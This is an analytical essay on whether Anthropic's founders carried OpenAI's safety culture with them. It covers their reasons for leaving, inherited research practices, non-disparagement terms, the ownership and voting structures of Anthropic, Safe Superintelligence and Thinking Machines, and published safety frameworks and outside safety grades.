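Amodei's public explanation for leaving OpenAI has become harsher over the years. In 2020 he spoke of a shared goal. In 2023 he told Fortune that a group within OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models also needed alignment or safety work (*Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). He said the group's members trusted one another and wanted to work together. In 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he hinted at insincerity, asking how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". More recently he has spoken openly of leaders whose motives were not sincere, and in June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people they don't trust (Business Today, 2026).

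Amodei may simply have become franker, since people leaving a company have good reasons to be polite. According to Hagey, the distrust existed well before 2020. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay only if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

But Anthropic's stake in the story has grown as well. Hagey reports that the company internally calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. That brand benefits if people believe the founders left over safety, while OpenAI would look better if they had left over status. Statements that don't help the speaker therefore deserve more trust. For example, one founder admits in *Building Anthropic* that they were reluctant to leave, partly because they doubted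 that more AI labs would make the world better off.

The founders also differ about whether they were reacting against OpenAI. Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something". But in the filmed conversation, a founder says they felt unable to continue their work at OpenAI and had to do it by themselves.

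People may leave OpenAI for reasons other than safety. Sutskever testified under oath that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision". He said the purpose of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was to do a new and different kind of research.

### Practices on both sides of the move

The actions of Anthropic's founders before, during and after their time at OpenAI are easier to check than their reasons for leaving. If a practice appears at both companies but the founders had it before they joined OpenAI, selection is a better explanation than inheritance from OpenAI.

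| Practice | Earliest sign | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on scale | Amodei's speech-recognition work at Baidu, 2014–15 | GPT-2 (2019), scaling laws and GPT-3 (2020) | Claude models, from 2023 |
| Training from human feedback | Joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Experiments on language models from 2019, ChatGPT (2022) | Constitutional AI (2022) |
| Interpretability | Olah's work at Google, by 2015 | Olah's team, 2018–2020 | Olah's team, from 2021 |
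| Caution about publication | Amodei's argument with Brockman, early 2016 | Charter (2018), GPT-2 (2019) | Publishes safety research, but little on making models more capable |
| Putting careful people at the frontier | Altman's email to Musk, 2015 | Charter (2018) | The "race to the top" |
| Non-disparagement terms | Already common in American severance agreements | In exit agreements until 2024 | In severance agreements until 2024 |

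The belief in scaling is the clearest case of inheritance. Amodei had noticed before joining OpenAI that larger models did better, but he credits Sutskever with confirming the idea by telling him that "the models just want to learn". He also says that Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, inspired him. The belief spread to other labs as researchers changed employers. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, soon circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models.

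Training from human feedback also came partly out of OpenAI. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Amodei, whose website describes him as a co-inventor, worked on it with Christiano, Tom Brown and researchers at DeepMind. Anthropic kept the method but partly replaced the human raters with constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles and its judgements guide the training. Amodei had complained that with ordinary human feedback, nobody could see what standard the raters were applying. Anthropic therefore inherited a research plan and made a technical improvement to it, rather than rejecting how OpenAI worked.

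Interpretability and a broader interest in safety both fit selection, since both predate OpenAI. Chris Olah was already working on interpretability at Google, where he and Amodei also started *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tied worries about AI going wrong to the machine learning of the time. One problem it covered was how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its success. A founder recalls talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and describes it as partly an exercise in building consensus.

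Amodei was also cautious about publication before he joined OpenAI. In early 2016 he shared a house in San Francisco with his sister and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned with AI risk. On a visit, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole country what was coming. According to Hagey, Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive subjects. Brockman came to see this disagreement as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei joined OpenAI that summer, when it still favoured openness, so he may have influenced its later caution more than it influenced his.

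The belief that careful people should build the most powerful systems themselves passed from OpenAI's founders to Anthropic's with little change. OpenAI's founders used it to justify competing with Google, and Anthropic's founders later used it to justify competing with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) supports it by saying that the company's best safety work has come from its most capable models. Anthropic's founders add that if a careful lab succeeds commercially, customers, staff and regulators will expect the same care from its rivals, and the rivals will copy it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic's founders having inherited the belief from OpenAI, since it was already in OpenAI's Charter and they did not fall out with the company over it. However, they discussed it among themselves, so they did not simply take it for granted.

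Anthropic's founders do not seem to have made a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer rival and help it. They kept OpenAI's reason for building AI and wrote new conditions for stopping, which became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The founders' reaction against OpenAI is easiest to see in how they describe working together. In *Building Anthropic* they praise the company's "low politics", and call it dysfunctional when one part of a company thinks it is repairing damage done by another. One of them says an early lesson was to "make less promises and keep more of them". One would expect former OpenAI executives to draw these lessons after Altman's conflicting assurances and the duelling reviews. The lessons concern trust between colleagues more than dangerous technology, although mistrust can make a lab less safe. The founders were describing their own company,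 and one of them acknowledged that they all see it from an unusual vantage point.

### Did the founders bring the race with them?

Critics, including some in the AI safety community, argue that Anthropic's founders mainly brought OpenAI's haste with them. Four of the eight founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which has ten authors, and six co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI held back the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but these two papers showed competitors how models improve with size and how well a very large one works.

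Hao's reporting adds to the case against Amodei in particular. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them to extend its lead. Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. At the time, a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues wanted to grow the models more gradually because they thought that would be more measured and predictable, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Amodei. GPT-3 then helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

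The founders reply that safety research needed larger models. In *Building Anthropic*, they say human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models were not clever enough to learn from it. They also did the scaling research as part of OpenAI's safety team, on the theory that good forecasts would make people take the risks seriously. And they argue that refusing to build would only leave the decisions to people who care less about safety.

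The argument about human feedback supports building GPT-2 more than building GPT-3. The first GPT was probably too limited for the conversations about human values that Amodei had in mind. But OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models, in 2019, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and its 2020 work on summarising text used models of up to 6.7 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 26 times as many as the largest of these. Safety research at the time didn't require a jump of that size.

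It is harder to judge whether someone else would have built such models anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, and had far more money than OpenAI. But Hao reports that Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This suggests OpenAI made the race start sooner, perhaps by years, but doesn't show that it would never have started otherwise. Amodei's group deserves much of the responsibility for GPT-3, but it had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

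The critics and the founders largely agree that in 2019 Amodei believed a careful lab should train powerful models quickly but release them cautiously. This was an attitude to risk as well as a research plan, and OpenAI's leaders supported it. It fits the prediction that founders who disagree with their parent company will keep whatever they did not disagree about. If Anthropic inherited a safety culture from OpenAI, that culture is more likely to include this belief than a general willingness to slow down.

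### Promises not to criticise

Both labs also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise them, a practice their founders had little reason to publicise. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking for a lifelong promise, which staff also had to agree to keep secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

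Within weeks, Anthropic faced questions too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to shares people had already earned. Anthropic had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had begun removing the terms on June 1, about two weeks after the news about OpenAI. It said it would not enforce old agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

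Anthropic's founders may have copied these terms from OpenAI, but their lawyers could also have taken them from a standard contract, so convergence explains the terms at least as well as inheritance. The terms do not fit reaction, because one might expect people who had left a company over distrust of its leaders to protect critics from the start, and Anthropic dropped the terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

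The terms also make accounts of either company harder to rely on. Until mid-2024, some of the people best placed to contradict the founders had signed agreements not to, and at OpenAI they could not disclose that they had signed. Their silence in those years is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

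## Ownership and funding at three companies founded from OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, but they made different choices about who owns the company, who can remove its leaders and whether it needs customers. These differences suggest that founders don't simply reproduce their previous employer's incentives. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before ChatGPT's release and the others left after it.

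### The structure the founders knew

OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing, more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit. Investors and staff could own part of the company, but their profits were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission.

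Anthropic's founders spent most of their last two years at OpenAI under these rules. The rules, which looked strict, governed the board, but Amodei's complaint was about the handful of executives who made the decisions.

Sutskever and Murati also saw the board try and fail to remove Altman. In November 2023 the directors, including Sutskever, fired him and made Murati interim chief executive. Altman returned within days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. An outside review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and offered its staff jobs, and the staff also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares.

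In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the profit ceilings and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake in the company and appoints and removes its directors. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the Foundation keeps this control as long as it holds a special class of stock.

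The strictest parts of OpenAI's new structure came out of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the non-profit can also halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.

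It is hard to tell how well this works. The Foundation and the company have nearly the same board members, and the Foundation gains if the company does. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights; it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, 2026). Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) has set out what OpenAI would need to disclose before outsiders could judge whether it is keeping to the terms.

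### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

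This legal form mostly protects directors who want to be careful. If shareholders complain that the board gave up profit to delay a model, the board can answer that the law required it to consider other interests too. But the law doesn't require a board to choose caution, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, not people whom a dangerous model might harm. Musk's xAI also began as a public benefit corporation and gave up the status in 2024.

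Directors help to supervise the chief executive, so it matters a lot who picks them. In spring 2023 Anthropic gave some of that power to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees control a special class of stock, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the original schedule as one director out of five, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

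According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, the overseer is also one of the largest shareholders. Anthropic created the trust several months before Altman was fired, so if its founders were reacting to OpenAI, they were reacting to the board they had known in 2019 and 2020.

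Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party, which gives them time to act through their directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model.

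The trust has also been slow to use its power. The blogger loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each board seat in early October 2026. The trust's appointees seem to have held a majority for only a few weeks, because one of its four directors, Vas Narasimhan, joined in April and another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced Kreps, which left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders for five months. During that time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the board supervises, was entitled to break a tie.

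The trustees' expertise also matters. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team and who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. When Anthropic filed its S-1, one seat was empty and the other four were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That seems right. One might trust these four to notice that a chief executive is misleading them, which was the complaint about OpenAI, but it is less clear that they would notice a badly designed safety test.

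### One share with half the votes

The 2026 filing added a second source of control. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds the share. The eighth founder, Ben Mann, is not an owner, though Anthropic still calls Mann a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

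The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If they have no majority, its votes follow those of the public's shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% without losing control.

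Extra votes for the founders were not part of Anthropic's original design. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that its leaders would have them for the first time, to insulate them from shareholder pressure. That insulation could serve safety, but technology founders commonly seek it when they go public, whatever they think of AI risk. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Common industry practice explains the founders' extra votes at least as well as any lesson from OpenAI.

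The trust's powers have no expiry date, but they can be amended. Mowshowitz interprets the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a separate class of stock for such votes, Class E, which votes on only a few matters and pays nothing. At OpenAI in 2023, a popular chief executive and the staff defeated the board through informal pressure. Anthropic's charter gives a similar alliance a legal way to overrule the trust. This might rescue the company from foolish trustees, or it might let popular leaders remove trustees who get in their way.

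The table pairs each main ownership or funding arrangement with the problem at OpenAI that it would have eased, whether or not the founders had that problem in mind.

| Trouble at OpenAI | Anthropic's device | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Donations could not pay for computing | A company with ordinary investors and no ceiling on profits | Investors expect a return |
| Overseers had ties to the people they oversaw | Trustees without a financial stake elect four of seven directors | The founders helped to choose the first trustees |
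| One backer, Microsoft, also supplied the computers | Several suppliers own shares, mostly without votes | Suppliers have power through their contracts |
| A few executives held most of the power | Seven founders vote one share by majority | They are old colleagues, and two are siblings |
| Staff and investors reversed the board's decision | Founders and employees have formal votes | Staff can still threaten to leave |

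Because the trust, which is meant to be independent of management, elects most of the board, the Nasdaq exchange counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee.

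### Suppliers who are also shareholders

All of these devices concern votes, and one objection is that most commercial pressure doesn't come through votes. A shareholder who can't remove a director can still sell, a customer can switch to a rival, and the company still has to pay its rent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.2 billion, which is less than the commitments due in those twelve months, even before salaries.

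Anthropic can cover the gap for now, since it expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale. But it ordered capacity on the assumption of fast growth. If it held back a model for six months, it would lose six months of sales and still owe rent on that capacity, while a lab with few fixed costs would mainly lose the sales.

Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and used its chips. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offers notes to cover the rent, and the interest on them compounds instead of being due in cash. Under terms like these, a pause that hurt revenue could also delay funding meant to support the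 company during the pause.

The share sale eased this a little. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion of their promised money up front, so Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get it. Seven technology companies bought shares without ordinary voting rights in a private sale alongside the public one. Amazon, which had invested earlier, owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, also mostly without voting rights. Zinner notes that nobody has shown a supplier using its contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic. But managers who know the conditions will take them into account even if no supplier presses them to.

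The founders also have a personal financial interest in the company's growth. According to the filing, each has about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have made an unusual pledge to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They would still gain if the company grew, although another billion may not change how they live. The charities that receive the other 80% will also want the company to be worth a lot.

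Mowshowitz points to another passage of the filing, in which Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous thing a lab could do. A trust can elect directors who worry about it, but they will be supervising a company that has told investors it must go ahead.

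### Safe Superintelligence

When Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. The founders said that product cycles would not distract the staff and that the business model would shield their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. In their founding statement, they also said that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so that they could "scale in peace".

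The company broke with OpenAI much more sharply than Anthropic did. Its founders chose to have no customers and to avoid the release dates that had caused so many arguments at OpenAI. Investors readily funded this approach, providing $1 billion in the first few months, another $2 billion in spring 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and about $7 billion in all by August 2026. That total is a tenth of what Anthropic owes under its contracts in a single year.

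Investors may be patient, but they expect a return, and the $32 billion valuation only makes sense if the company eventually produces something immensely valuable. The backers include Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google supplies the company with Google's own AI chips, so here too a supplier of computing is also a shareholder.

In 2025 Meta tried to acquire Sutskever's company, and he refused. Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta that June, and Sutskever took over his role. Turning down such an offer is costly, which suggests that Sutskever meant what he said about independence. The refusal is little evidence of caution, since an ambitious founder who expected the company to be worth far more soon would also have refused.

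Sutskever has since softened the promise. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw the appeal of staying out of the commercial "rat race", but now thought it more important for people to see powerful AI in use gradually, before it becomes overwhelming. He also said the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time. Reports of a first model had appeared by August 2026. OpenAI has long defended its releases with much the same argument, that society needs time to adapt and developers learn from use. Sutskever may have brought this belief from OpenAI and set it aside for a while, or he may have reached it again because the reasoning is good. The belief would also be convenient for a company starting to need revenue.

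Outsiders have very little evidence for judging the company's safety culture. It has published no known safety framework, and its public account of safety consists mostly of the founding statement and Sutskever's interviews, in which he has compared the aim to nuclear safety and spoken of building an AI that cares about sentient life. Neither covers what an employee should do when a test goes wrong. The company has no product, and most safety frameworks concern models that people can use, so it has a reasonable excuse until it releases a model. But a lab that avoids commercial pressure by releasing nothing also avoids scrutiny from customers, reporters and outside testers, who find faults in released models.

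### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's Thinking Machines, announced in February 2025, instead planned from the beginning to build products and learn about safety from their use. In its founding statement, the company promised to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, to share methods for building safe systems, and to help outside researchers by publishing code and data. It relied on testing under real conditions and monitoring models after release. This is close to OpenAI's approach while Murati was in charge of its technology, and it is the clearest case among the three companies of founders keeping OpenAI's stated view of safety. The company's first product, Tinker, was released in October 2025 and lets customers adapt existing models to their own purposes.

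Murati's company does differ from OpenAI in who controls it. According to press reports on the company's first fundraising, she has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares carry 100 votes each, and the team agreed to let her cast them. These arrangements mean that nobody at the company could remove her the way OpenAI's directors removed Altman.

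Murati's voting control over her board may be a reaction to November 2023, when she spent a weekend as interim head of OpenAI during its crisis. Anthropic's trust is a safeguard against a chief executive who might need overruling, whereas Murati's structure is a safeguard against the board. How careful her company is therefore depends almost entirely on her. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public good, but she can outvote all the others.

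Investors including Nvidia and AMD accepted these terms and put in about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion.

The voting arrangements at Thinking Machines did not keep its founding team together. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and three others returned to OpenAI in January 2026, including the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Press accounts of the January split describe disputes about leadership and business direction and barely mention safety. People who had left OpenAI because they couldn't accept its attitude to risk would probably not have returned so readily, so the three's earlier move to Thinking Machines is poor evidence of a difference in safety culture.

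The prospect of nearly all employees quitting defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Every structure described here is vulnerable to the same threat, including one in which a founder holds a majority of the votes and is safe from directors and shareholders.

### What computing costs

The founders of all three companies avoided something they had reason to dislike at OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders can't lose a general shareholder vote as long as they agree, Murati can't lose a board vote, and Safe Superintelligence had no customers to satisfy. These arrangements look like a reaction to OpenAI, although founders usually want control even without a bad experience at a previous employer.

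All three companies sold shares to investors at high prices and took money from companies that make or rent out AI chips. None adopted the ceiling on profits or the controlling non-profit that OpenAI had in 2020. OpenAI has since become more like them. It is now also a public benefit corporation, and in June 2026 it filed confidentially for a share sale of its own (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

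Much of the financial pressure comes from the research plan. Anthropic's founders kept OpenAI's belief in scale, and within a few years they faced the same kind of computing costs, but many times larger. Any lab that sets out to train the largest models will need a great deal of outside money, whether or not it copies OpenAI's incentives. xAI needed it too, though its founder is very different from Anthropic's.

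Safe Superintelligence is the most useful case for telling the two apart, because Sutskever no longer holds the belief in its old form. In the same November 2025 interview, he argued that the years of getting results mainly from scale were over and that progress again depended on new ideas. He also said that his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers, so a lab without customers can do serious research with less. His different research plan lowered his company's costs and, for two years, gave it more freedom to wait. If its ideas turn out to need testing at the scale of Anthropic's models, $7 billion will not last long, and the company will have to find customers or a richer owner.

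## Published safety policies and outside grades

A lab's safety framework sets out when the people its ownership structure puts in charge should stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Most leading developers now publish a framework, and outside experts grade them, so frameworks are one of the easier ways to compare a lab's approach to safety with that of its founders' previous employer.

### How a safety framework works

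Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It consists mainly of rules that require Anthropic to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic grouped the rules into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs.

For biological weapons, Anthropic first describes the ability it is worried about, which is roughly that a model could substantially help someone with only a basic scientific education. It tests new models for that ability, and tests again after a set time or a set increase in computing power. Testers must try hard to get dangerous help from the model, as a real attacker would, so they often use a version that hasn't learned to refuse. If the model reaches that level of ability, Anthropic must have tight security to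 prevent theft of the model, and safeguards on its use, such as filters that block dangerous answers.

Anthropic's most demanding promise in the 2023 policy was to pause if those protections weren't ready, which meant holding back the model and, if necessary, not training a more powerful one. This commitment is the best guide to safety culture in the document, because a lab can run tests and write reports without slowing down.

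The people who apply the rules have considerable discretion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and most of the thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark was risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice.

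### From the spin-out to its parent

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The policies share an if-then structure but use different terms. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" capability levels, while Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and matches each one to a security standard devised by the research organisation RAND.

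Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. By SaferAI's count, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Six others, including Mistral, had made the promise but not kept it.

Here a safety practice seems to have spread from Anthropic to its founders' previous employer, OpenAI, and to other rivals. This didn't require founders to move between labs, because anyone could read the RSP on Anthropic's website. OpenAI may not have copied it, though. The British government had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI had announced in October that it was working on one. Both labs may partly have been responding to that request.

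Anthropic credited METR, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, with originating the idea of a safety framework. The founders of METR and the Alignment Research Center, like Anthropic's, had worked at OpenAI. So former OpenAI staff developed the framework at two organisations, but they can't have brought it from OpenAI, which had nothing like it when they left. At most they brought a shared worry about where the technology was going, which some of them had before they joined.

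State laws have since made publishing a safety framework hard to avoid. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one that covers thresholds, protections and internal governance, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. Publishing a framework was some evidence about a lab's culture in 2023, when it was voluntary and unusual, but it is much weaker evidence now.

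### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies have done as well as what they have written. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mostly on public documents and press reports. It also sent each company a survey, and five answered.

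Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American scale, from A (4 points) to F (0). Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The table gives the results for the companies most relevant to this question.

| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
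|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic led five of the six areas, and OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. But Anthropic's overall score, the highest in the group, is only a C+. For existential safety, meaning plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, the reviewers gave both companies a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

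Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the expert reviewers share its concerns. A panel of economists or software developers might have graded the companies more generously, but it is less clear that they would have ranked them differently.

How much a company discloses probably affects its rank more than the panel's opinions do. A company that publishes a lot gives reviewers more to credit, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. One of the six areas, information sharing, rewards openness, and Anthropic got its best grade there, a B+. When I recalculate the averages from the published letter grades without that area, I get about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 0.3 for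 xAI, so the ranking of these three doesn't depend on the information sharing grade.

### Whistleblowing

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The whistleblowing indicators are about the closest the index comes to measuring safety culture, since a lab where people can't report a problem is unlikely to give safety much weight.

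The institute compared each company's whistleblowing policy with international standards on 29 points and scored each point from 0 to 10.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
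| Concerns specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Mistral averaged 0.5. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their full policies. Google's score comes largely from its survey answers, so a company can score well without publishing its policies.

Anthropic and OpenAI, where its founders previously worked, have almost the same average score, but they did well on different measures. Anthropic got full marks for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived regulators or outside testers, while OpenAI got 2 out of 10. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for telling the person about progress within three months, while Anthropic got no marks for either. Neither company commits to watching for retaliation, such as a quiet demotion, in the year after an investigation ends.

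A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta's average is respectable, but in 2026 the company was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. The penalty is $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers also judged that OpenAI's record didn't match its policy. They cited OpenAI's firing of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive, in January 2026 after she opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination.

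The institute found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic since its summer 2025 edition. This counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. Staff may be silent because managers treat them well, but also because they are unusually loyal or expect complaints to go badly. The institute found no reported cases at Mistral or DeepSeek either, though the reviewers gave both failing grades on governance.

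The two policies scored almost the same, so the difference between Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C presumably reflects the companies' legal structures and track records, which are harder to copy than a policy. Anthropic's founders made deliberate changes in both areas after leaving OpenAI, so the difference fits better with the founders reacting against OpenAI than with them bringing its safety culture along.

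### Parents and offspring in the index

If founders reliably brought a safety culture with them, a spin-out should score close to its parent, and two spin-outs from the same parent should have similar scores. The index allows a rough check of this. Anthropic is a spin-out of OpenAI, and xAI is one in a looser sense. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Parent | Parent's score | Offspring | Offspring's score | Difference |
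|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Anthropic | 2.66 | +0.38 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | xAI | 0.65 | −1.63 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Mistral | 0.33 | −1.68 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Mistral | 0.33 | −0.99 |

The two labs that OpenAI alumni helped to found score 2.01 points apart on the index, which is most of the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic at the top and Mistral at the bottom.

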